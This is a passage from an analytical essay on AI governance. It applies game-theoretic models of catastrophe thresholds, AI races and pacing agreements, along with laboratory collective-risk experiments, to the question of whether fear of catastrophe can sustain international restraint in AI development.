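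Barrett's broad conclusion holds in either version. Over the widest range, countries acting separately need a loss about 42 times as large as the group does, compared with about 8 times when they know the threshold. But this gap grows gradually as the range widens, so countries need not know the threshold exactly. As long as the range is no wider than half of what a lone defector would withdraw by giving up, shaving is not the main temptation, and the treaty requires no larger a loss than if the threshold were known to be at the top of the range. With a range of 593 to 607, for example, the required loss is about 431, only slightly more than the 420.5 required with a known threshold.

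Such a treaty has a small safety margin, which Barrett's model with a known threshold does not allow. The countries abate 607 because the threshold might be that high, although its average is 600. For AI, abatement stands for restraint, so abating to the top of the range means stopping at the lowest capability that might prove catastrophic.

A treaty can work under more uncertainty with few parties than with many, because each party's defection changes the total by more. In the earlier case of two countries that had to abate 10 between them, the treaty needed a loss of 8 to make defection unattractive. If the threshold is anywhere from 9 to 11, the treaty needs a loss of about 10. That range extends 10 per cent either side of the average, whereas the range from 593 to 607 extends just over 1 per cent.

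For AI, whether the fear of catastrophe deters cheating depends on how far one violation would advance a state, relative to the range of capability in which catastrophe might begin. Suppose expert estimates of the threshold span five generations of models and a state expects to gain one generation by cheating. It would face only a fraction of the risk of crossing the whole range, and may well take the chance. If a single secret project could cross the whole range, the fear of catastrophe would deter cheating almost as well as it would with a known threshold.

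A first-mover advantage makes shaving even more tempting. If each unit of lead gives a state an extra benefit of 1, the loss needed to deter the state rises by 20 when the range of possible thresholds is 20 units wide, and by 300 when it is 300 units wide.

### When the safe level is the present one

In Barrett's model, countries are heading for the catastrophe and must pay to avoid it. Diekert's *Threatening thresholds?* (2017) starts instead from a level of use that everybody knows is safe. Its example is a freshwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if users draw it down too far. Nobody knows where that point is, but past use has done no harm. In each period, the users decide whether to take more.

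When users take more, they learn only whether the new level is safe. If it is, they still don't know how close the threshold is. If overshooting slightly is as bad as overshooting by a lot, small steps have no advantage. The users therefore expand once, at the start, or never. The more valuable their present use is, the less risk they will take by expanding.

If present use is valuable enough, leaving it unchanged is a Nash equilibrium, even though nobody knows where the threshold lies. If it is less valuable, the users may expand their use by more than is good for them as a group, since each keeps its own gain while all share the risk. If the expansion does not cross the threshold, they can stop at the new level. Diekert concludes that the sharp distinction between known and unknown thresholds no longer holds when decisions are made over time.

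This is consistent with Barrett's arithmetic. His uniform example also has a risk-free level of abatement, but reaching it is expensive, whereas Diekert's users are already at a safe level. The same game can also have a bad equilibrium in which everyone empties the reservoir at once because they expect the others to. In one example, Diekert (2015) finds that caution remains the less risky choice unless the others are highly likely to be aggressive.

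AI resembles the reservoir in one way, since existing systems have not caused a global catastrophe, so a freeze at the current level might look safe to everyone. But Diekert's basic model makes three assumptions that may not hold for AI. First, users find out immediately if they have crossed the threshold, whereas an AI system might do its damage long after its developers built it. Second, the threshold is fixed. Third, users care only about how much water they get, not whether they get more than their neighbours. A state that fears falling behind may value the status quo much less than one that merely enjoys the benefits of existing systems.

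According to Diekert, most earlier models of such collapses assume some chance of collapse each year. In those models, collapse eventually comes even if everyone stops expanding. If AI risk worked this way, a freeze would be harder to defend because it would only postpone the catastrophe.

Other theoretical results are mixed. Diekert reports a 2013 model by Aflaki in which greater uncertainty leads users of a shared resource to consume more, while greater ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the odds themselves, can lead them to consume less. This may be because people who cannot put odds on a danger prepare for a bad case. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ so widely that ambiguity may describe them better than agreed odds. Diekert also cites a 2016 model by Miller and Nkuiya in which the danger of collapse depends on how heavily countries use the resource. That danger enlarges stable coalitions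 and in some cases sustains full cooperation. Schmidt accepts that uncertainty about a threshold's location often removes its stabilising effect, but adds that countries have another reason to cooperate because spreading abatement over time saves money.

### Early warning

Because the width of the range matters so much, research that narrows it might save a treaty that would otherwise fail. Some natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Barrett notes that this pattern, called critical slowing down, is consistent with many abrupt climate shifts in the distant past. Researchers can look for it as a warning sign, but they may miss a threshold or detect one that does not exist.

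Better information may also have no effect until the range is narrow enough. If the loss is 1,000 in the 20-country example, narrowing the range from 300 units to 100 does not save the treaty, because the loss would still have to be 3,150; the range has to shrink to about 33 units. Barrett and Dannenberg make the same point about their dividing line, and add that warnings of this kind arrive late, when countries may have few options besides adapting to the damage or engineering the climate.

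Waiting for a precise warning can cancel the benefit of the precision. Suppose that waiting doubles the cost of abatement, raising *c* from 1 to 2, and that the warning puts the threshold at exactly 600. The treaty then holds only if crossing the threshold would cause a loss of at least about 870. If the countries had acted early on the rough estimate of 590 to 610, a loss of 590 would have been enough. A warning that came as AI developers neared the danger could have the same drawback if restraint had become more costly by then, for instance because whole industries depended on the next generation of models.

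Barrett jokingly suggests that countries could solve the problem with a Doomsday Machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe if greenhouse gases reached a set level. He compares this with the American "fiscal cliff" of 2012, when automatic tax rises and spending cuts were due to take effect unless Congress passed a new law by midnight on 31 December. The deadline was exact, but the economy would not have gone into recession immediately, so some people called it a fiscal slope.

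He advises looking for ways to encourage cooperation that do not depend on a catastrophe threshold, such as trade restrictions. An AI treaty could set such a penalty for exceeding a negotiated limit, which the parties would know because they chose it. They would have to detect violations and impose the penalty themselves.

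## Models of AI races with a shared catastrophe

An AI race differs in two ways from the climate problem that Barrett's treaties address. A state that moves ahead in AI development may win a prize, such as military superiority or control of new industries. And the danger comes from the most advanced system anyone has built, not from everyone's combined activity.

Several formal models now include one or both of these features. They differ on how far fear of a catastrophe can restrain a race, largely because of their different assumptions about how quickly a rival can respond.

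### A prize for crossing

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an online essay, explains why a prize makes cooperation harder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks.) Overfishing shrinks the catch, so the reward for breaking a fishing agreement falls as the damage grows. Using AI doesn't deplete its capability, and whoever leads may be able to extend the lead.

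The essay also gives a good reason to doubt that the prize is real. A state that races is less likely to make its system safe, so it may lose control of the system and win nothing. But states may race anyway if their decision-makers believe in the prize.

### One system is enough

Extra members help in Barrett's model because they share the work, but in an AI race each extra party is one more that could cross the threshold. If each party independently has a 1 per cent chance of crossing it through recklessness or misjudgement, the probability that all *N* parties stay below it is 0.99ᴺ, which is 98 per cent for two parties and 82 per cent for twenty. If the 1 per cent is a yearly risk, the probability for two parties also falls to 82 per cent after ten years. The number of parties matters less if they would all go wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the same faulty safety test.

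A party that trails the leader adds no danger by catching up, so fear of the catastrophe restrains only the leader. The others are free to close the gap, which gives the leader a reason to keep going.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to model such a race. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to finish sooner. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another. They choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they know to respond to each other. In later models where they can respond, information mostly helps.

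*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race if the market is large enough, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and disaster becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

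*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models a long game with many players, in which cooperation can hold if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishments are credible. But the players' payoffs include no shared catastrophe. They stay in the agreement for access to each other's research, so we can learn little from the model about whether fear of a catastrophe could also keep them in it.

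### Small steps across an uncertain range

When nobody knows where the threshold lies, a state that cheats once may run only a small risk of catastrophe. In a race, it faces the same temptation again after every step that doesn't cause one.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten steps, and that a state raises the value of everything it has by 25 per cent each time it gets one step further ahead of its rival. That gain makes up for a risk of up to 20 per cent of losing everything. The first step carries a risk of 1 in 10. If it doesn't cross the threshold, nine possible places remain, so the second step carries a risk of 1 in 9, and by the fifth the risk is 1 in 6. The state takes all five steps and is indifferent about the sixth. Together the five steps carry an even chance of crossing the threshold, although none carries a risk above 17 per cent.

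A state on its own might accept that gamble, because five such gains would triple what it has. But in a race its rival takes the same steps, so both face an even chance of catastrophe and neither gets ahead.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a similar problem with two firms. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a firm that stops developing cannot start again. Disaster strikes as if the more advanced firm had crossed a threshold at an unknown level of technology. At each moment, a firm weighs the percentage gain in profit from advancing its technology slightly against the added chance of disaster.

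If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends. It can go no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stay where it was. The firms may well reach that point, because a firm that stops earlier lets its rival continue and take the lead.

In one of the paper's illustrative examples, the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as technology advances, each firm's share depends on its lead, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises steadily. By the paper's formulas, two firms that always moved together would do best to stop at a technology level of about 1.0, after running a 22 per cent risk of disaster. In an equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute, both firms continue to about 3.5, and the risk reaches 78 per cent. They stop there because the danger of the next step then outweighs the value of a lead.

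### A race that countries decide once

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to limiting risk. In the model, exactly one of them will build AGI first.

- The country that comes first gets *A*, and the other gets *B* from adopting the technology later.
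- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half.
- If either accelerates, both pay *c*, which covers risks such as losing control of the AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

The table gives one country's expected payoffs when *A* = 10, *B* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 4. The other country's payoffs are symmetric.

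| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 = **6** | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* = 0.4 |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* = 3.6 | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* = **2** |

Accelerating against a restrained rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) = 1.6 from the better odds but loses *c* = 4 by accelerating, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) were greater than *c*, each country would do better by accelerating whatever its rival did, and the two would be in a prisoners' dilemma.

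Both countries racing is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival races loses *c* whether or not it races too. Raising *c* doesn't change this, so even if *c* were 100, two countries that each expected the other to race would both race.

A country's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival. Accelerating always gains it 1.6, and loses it 4 only if the rival would have held back. It does better to hold back if it thinks the rival will do the same with probability above 1.6/4, or 0.4. A larger loss lowers this threshold, so if *c* were 16, a probability above 0.1 would be enough.

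This result depends on two assumptions: that one reckless country causes as much expected harm as two, and that it does so even if the careful country gets to AGI first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing the first assumption would change the game. In this example, if a second racer added more than 1.6 to each country's expected loss, a country would hold back even against a racing rival, and restraint would be the only equilibrium.

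The model also has no catastrophe threshold. A country incurs the loss by choosing a faster pace, and even the baseline pace ends in AGI. The model therefore tests whether the loss is large enough to outweigh the gain from racing, but not whether anyone could identify the capability level at which the danger begins.

In a longer version, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round and interim returns are the same at either pace. If the countries must commit to one pace for the whole race, restraint still requires a loss above 1.6. If they can respond to each other, each can threaten to race in every later round once the other accelerates. A country that cheats then gets only one round's head start, with a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in that round. By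 the report's formula, a loss of just over 0.16 is enough to deter it.

This works only if a country notices cheating within a round. The loss must also be larger if accelerating brings higher interim returns, for instance from selling better models. If a country that had to commit to one pace could earn 0.1 more each round by accelerating, the loss needed to deter it would rise from 1.6 to 2.5.

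Repeated play does not support cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoners' dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, decisive new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds a cumulative existential risk.

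### A gamble on superintelligence

Roussel and colleagues allow the states to be unequal, and they tie the danger to whoever wins. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control, *C*, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1
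- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which determines how closely the result follows from capability and speed.

Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a win by a state that raced carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A win by a state that paused carries no such risk.

The 15 per cent risk is an assumption, which the preprint supports with surveys. Between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. None of these figures measures how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, which is the quantity the model uses. The minimum *C* at which a mutual pause is an equilibrium depends heavily on this quantity. For two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the preprint's formulas give a minimum of 2.9 for a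 5 per cent risk, 1.6 for 15 per cent and 0.6 for 30 per cent.

Four strategic situations are possible:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races to overtake it.
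- **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, and neither has a reason to race.

The table applies the formulas to equal states and to a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

| Cost of losing control, *C* | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |

A clear lead can therefore help or hurt. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a paused leader, which is worth the risk when *C* is 3 but not when *C* is 5. When *C* is 5, the leader will also pause in any case, so neither state needs to trust the other.

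Safe Harmony can occur in this model, unlike in the RAND model with a first-mover advantage, because a state that pauses might still win and would then prevent the catastrophe. If *C* is high enough, a state would rather take that chance than race. For two equal states, this rules out racing once *C* reaches about 8.9.

A smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier to achieve. Equal states need a *C* of 1.6 when *W* is 1, but only 0.8 when *W* is 0.7.

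### Why uncertainty helps here

Raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 has nearly the same effect on equal states as reducing the prize. The cost needed for a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, and the cost at which racing stops being an equilibrium falls from 8.9 to 2.2. This looks like the opposite of Barrett's result, in which uncertainty undermines a treaty.

In Barrett's model, a country doesn't know whether a small lapse will bring on the catastrophe, which reduces the expected punishment for lapsing. The uncertainty in Roussel and colleagues' model is about whether racing will make a state win, so it reduces the expected reward for racing. When *σ* is 0.1, racing against an equal rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but when *σ* is 0.2, the chance rises only to 68 per cent. Winning by racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe at both values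 of *σ*.

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. Their formulas don't quite support this, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so one of them always builds it. Doubt about feasibility would reduce the chances of both victory and catastrophe, leaving the balance between them much the same. In the model, states do have less reason to race when extra speed is unlikely to decide the result. Doubt about who would win a race, together with confidence about where the danger begins, would help an agreement most.

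### Evidence that fear is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring states closer to a mutual pause. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a statement on extinction risk signed the same year by hundreds of researchers and several heads of AI companies. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the AI safety institutes that followed.

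This is good evidence that concern about AI spread quickly in 2023, but weaker evidence about the model's *C*. The cited polls are mainly American, and because each was taken only once, they show how worried people were but not whether the worry was growing. A government can sign a declaration or found an institute without deciding that it would rather lose the race than risk a catastrophe. The preprint has no comparable evidence on how China's leaders weigh losing the race against risking a catastrophe.

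The perceived prize may also have grown. Roussel and colleagues themselves mention that the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Abraham and colleagues cite a July 2025 White House plan that stresses American leadership in AI. The preprint's conclusion that a moratorium may be closer than people assume depends on the other variables staying the same.

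Recent statements from company heads seem to bear on the question more directly. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A player in a coordination game would answer as Hassabis did, but so might a player in a prisoners' dilemma, who gains if the others believe him and stop.

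### Racing or pacing

In September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh followed *Racing to Ruin* with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which two firms can slow down, stop and start again. Its model is the closest in this section to the claim about known thresholds, because both firms know exactly where the danger begins.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard of disaster that stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, the hazard remains until the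 threshold catches up.

A firm's profit grows exponentially with its own capability, at rate *α*, and shrinks exponentially with its rival's, at a smaller rate *β*. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, an extra unit of capability multiplies the firm's own profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. The firms can race at speed 1 or advance at a slower speed *g*, which keeps them exactly at the safety threshold.

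The hazard may change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the firms. The possible outcomes then depend on two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.5 when *g* = 0.5. The firms' profits grow at rate 1 if both race and at rate 0.5 if both pace. Pacing is therefore better for both if the effective hazard is higher than the 0.5 they gain by racing together.

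The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, which equals 1. A leading firm gives up more if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, because the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profit. If the effective hazard exceeds 1, the leader still prefers to slow down for a while.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

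(The table covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. "Pacing only" means that racing at every opportunity is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that start too far above the threshold may still race.)

In the middle range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the safety threshold and the other is slightly behind. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.345 for each unit of its current profit. If it slows down until the follower catches up, and the follower then races on, it gets 0.340. If the follower slows down too, the formulas give the leader 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 per cent chance that the follower will do the same. It can take this risk because it sees what the follower does and can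 resume racing immediately.

### Why pacing can hold

Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms' strategies depend on everything that has happened so far. They find that the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing always leaves each firm at least as well off as mutual racing would.

The condition is necessary because no firm will accept an agreement that gives it less than it can guarantee by racing. A firm that starts level with its rival can guarantee at least the payoff it would get if both raced. If it races, its own capability sets the frontier, so the hazard is the same whether or not its rival keeps up, and a slower rival only raises the firm's profit.

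The condition is also sufficient, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops pacing. The rival sees a departure immediately, so a firm that cheats never gains a lead and gets the mutual-racing payoff, which is no better than its payoff from mutual pacing. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a racing rival.

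This is a much better result than Barrett's, in which a catastrophe well worth avoiding can still fail to deter a defector. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the parties can keep any agreement worth having, because rivals respond immediately and a firm gains nothing by moving first. Barrett's defector makes its gain before anyone reacts. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model would also gain something if it could hide its progress for a while.

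The threat to race forever has the weakness that Barrett saw in repeated games, because both firms would want to renegotiate once they were racing. But the simpler strategies underlying the table don't rely on that threat. If one firm pulls ahead, the other catches up, and then both return to pacing. The firm that cheated loses its lead, and neither firm has to carry out a punishment that hurts everyone.

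Pacing can be an equilibrium even if the danger doesn't begin abruptly at the threshold. In several of the paper's examples, the hazard rises from zero in proportion to the distance above the threshold, so a small step over it is almost harmless. The rival's reaction deters that first step more than the step's own risk does.

But if the firms have already gone too far past the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up is no longer worthwhile, and they race. In the paper's example, the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the discount rate is 3. The paper's formulas imply that two equally advanced firms will then wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold. If both race from the threshold, they pass that point after about an eighth of a unit of time. If they had started at the threshold, fear of the same hazard would have kept them there.

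Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth. With *g* = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later.

An agreement that the firms can keep may still be unsafe. If future profits are valuable enough, there are equilibria in which the firms take turns at risky development above the threshold and so both earn more than they would by pacing. Since the disaster costs the firms only their profits, they ignore the harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted this harm.

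### From firms to states

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-maximising firms, though a footnote suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. However, a state might fear a catastrophe more than a firm does, because it would lose more than profits, or it might value its lead for reasons other than money.

The value of a quick response depends largely on whether the gains from leading arrive gradually. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead brings a small gain, and a rival can remove the lead by responding quickly. In the RAND model, whichever country reaches AGI first gets the whole prize, and the other cannot undo the result. In a race like that, a quick response helps only while both states are still some way from AGI. A state that expected to reach AGI in its next training run would have little to fear from a rival that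 promised to start racing afterwards.

The safety threshold is also simpler than any that states could rely on. It rises at a constant speed that nobody can influence, and both firms always know where it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms don't know where the danger is. They can still stop together, but they may have taken most of the risk by then.

### When states disagree about the loss

In most of these models, both players see the danger the same way. Abraham and colleagues assume a shared assessment of the risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective cost. Both papers suggest differing beliefs as a topic for later work.

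In the RAND example, one sceptical country is enough to make both countries race. Suppose one country still thinks the loss from accelerating would be 4, but its rival thinks it would be only 1. The rival expects to gain 1.6 and lose 1 by accelerating, so it races whatever the other does. The worried country expects this. It will suffer the loss whether or not it races, so it races too, and it would do the same if it thought the loss were 100.

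A similar problem arises in the pacing model. If two firms are level and one estimates the effective hazard at 0.4, below the lower cutoff of 0.5, that firm expects to do better by racing than by pacing forever. No promise or threat from a rival that estimates the hazard at 0.9 will change that.

Roussel and colleagues' model gives slightly less pessimistic results, because a worried state may pause alone. Suppose two states are equal except that the first puts *C* at 10 and the second puts it at 1, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The first pauses and gives up most of its chance of winning. The second races and wins 82 per cent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

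Two states that fear the catastrophe may still race if neither knows that the other fears it too. In the RAND example, a country will hold back only if it believes there is more than a 40 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is a sceptic, it will race, although the rival may share its fears and be racing for the same reason.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each learn only after a delay that the other has stopped. Each also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

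Raising the alarm in an already worried state therefore does little for an agreement. It reduces how much trust that state needs, but it doesn't affect a sceptical rival. Evidence that convinces the sceptic would do more, especially if both states see it and each knows the other has. Sharing the benefits could also help. In the RAND example, the country that puts the loss at 1 would stop wanting to race against a restrained rival if the loser received more than 5 of the winner's 10, instead of 2.

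## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a threshold

Game theory can show that restraint is an equilibrium, but not that real people will reach it. Researchers have tested whether people do by giving small groups money that they can lose if the group pays too little into a common fund. They designed the games with climate change in mind, so the players pay to avoid a catastrophe instead of holding back from a race towards one.

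### A known target and no discussion

Barrett took the game in his first example of a self-enforcing treaty from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players with €40 each had to put a total of at least €120 into a common account or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had left. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4, and the players could not talk to one another. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), the €120 would also pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so the players also had a charitable reason to contribute.

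Only five of the ten groups reached the target, although sharing the cost equally would have left each player with €20, and players in a group that failed could expect at most €4.

Other groups faced a 50 or 10 per cent chance of loss and did worse. At 10 per cent, failing was the sensible choice, because a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36. At 50 per cent, a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €20, the same amount they would have had left after giving a fair share. So only the groups facing a 90 per cent chance test Barrett's claim about large losses, and half of them failed even though they knew exactly where the threshold was.

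### Adding pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues let some groups announce their intentions in an experiment reported in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011). They recruited 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and used the same target of €120, with a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds, so every group had €36 in its account when players began choosing for themselves. In half the groups, everyone had given the same amount, while in the other half, three "poor" players had given €12 each and three "rich" players had given nothing.

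Half of the groups of each kind could make nonbinding pledges after the third and seventh rounds. The table gives the number of groups that reached the target.

| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Altogether, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. The difference is large, but with so few groups, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 11 per cent of the time. The players mostly kept their promises. In the last three rounds, groups of equal players pledged an average of €29.60 and gave €30, although they had little to gain from cooperating. Each could expect €17 if everyone stopped giving after the third round and €20 if everyone kept paying €2.

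Among unequal players, success depended on the rich giving early. In the first free round, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more. It is less clear that inequality itself does harm, because experiments by Milinski and others in 2011 and by Burton-Chellew and others in 2013 found no significant effect.

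Even very limited communication may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) tested a minimal form of communication in groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, with a target of 20 units per person, and reported that it reversed inaction.

### Uncertain loss and uncertain threshold

Barrett tested his theory with Astrid Dannenberg in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They used the ten-player game described earlier, with poker chips as the units. Each player had ten cheap chips that cost €0.10 each and ten expensive chips that cost €1 each.

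The 400 participants, also students at Magdeburg, were split into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of the game. The instructions did not mention the climate. After five practice games with changing partners, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone saw these figures, and then all ten players chose their real contributions once, at the same time. If a version of the game left something uncertain, a volunteer then spun a computerised wheel to determine it.

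| What the players knew | Mean total proposed | Mean total pledged | Mean total given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold 150, loss €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold 100–200, loss €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of the 20 groups gave 100 chips or fewer and so had no chance of reaching it. The other four had a chance of between 7 and 20 per cent, and all of them fell short when the wheel was spun.

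The incentives explain most of this. With a threshold of 150, each player ends up with €12.50 if everyone gives 15 chips, while a player who gives nothing when the others give 15 ends up with €2.75. When the threshold may be as high as 200, the group does best if everyone gives 20, which leaves each player with €10. But if the others give 20, a player who gives only the ten cheap chips can expect €18, because withholding the other ten adds a 10 per cent risk of losing €15.

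When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, only 18 per cent did so if the loss was fixed and 25 per cent if it was not. Only about a third of the players facing an uncertain threshold proposed the full 200 chips, and many explained afterwards that a lower target seemed more credible and so more likely to get others to give. Their average guess at the threshold was close to its true average, so they had not misunderstood the odds. Risk-averse players behaved no differently from the rest.

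Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, as Barrett had predicted. But the test was mild, because the loss was never less than €10, while a player could gain at most €5.25 by contributing nothing. Even the smallest possible loss was therefore enough to deter defection. We can learn little from this experiment about AI sceptics who doubt that there would be any catastrophe.

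In the two versions with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because a single player gave much less than promised and brought the loss on all ten. Those 2 players were only 1 per cent of the 200 participants, but they caused 10 per cent of the groups to fail. Larger groups are more exposed to this risk, just as an AI race becomes more dangerous when more parties could each cause the catastrophe.

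### How narrow the range must be

In the same game, the theoretical dividing line between success and failure is a range of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this by adding three ranges to the two they had already tried, with ten new groups for each new range. All five ranges had an average of 150 chips.

The table's second column shows how much a player can expect to gain by withholding one expensive chip if the others give enough to rule out the catastrophe. These gains are calculated from the game's payoffs.

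| Threshold | Gain from withholding a chip | Mean total given | Players who gave at least their pledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −€14.05 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145–155 | −€0.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 groups safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.20 | 117 | 55% | No group had a chance |
| 135–165 | €0.45 | 113 | 46% | No group had a chance |
| 100–200 | €0.80 | 77 | 18% | 1 group had a 7% chance |

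A 75-cent change in the value of withholding a chip thus reduced the average total by more than 36 chips. In the groups facing a threshold between 140 and 160, most players knew what the group needed. Sixty-nine per cent proposed a total of 160, and 64 per cent pledged the 16 chips each that this required, but only 33 per cent gave 16. The most generous of these groups gave 139 chips, one fewer than it needed to have any chance of reaching the threshold.

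The groups facing a threshold of 145–155 did well considering that ten people cannot split 155 chips equally. Some had to give 16 and others 15, with no way to settle who would give more. They were safe less often than the groups with a known threshold, but with ten groups of each kind the difference was not statistically significant.

These results support the theory's dividing line, although behaviour changed less abruptly than outcomes did. Players beyond the line still contributed far more than the zero that the theory predicts, but a total of 117 gave no protection because the threshold was at least 140.

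People may be able to cooperate without knowing a threshold to within a few per cent if crossing it would cause a large enough loss. Doubling the loss to €30 would have moved the dividing line to 31.6 chips, and the groups facing 140–160 should then have been able to cooperate. An AI catastrophe might be so damaging that states could cooperate despite a much wider range of possible thresholds, provided that their gains from cheating did not grow in proportion.

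### An uncertain threshold or none at all

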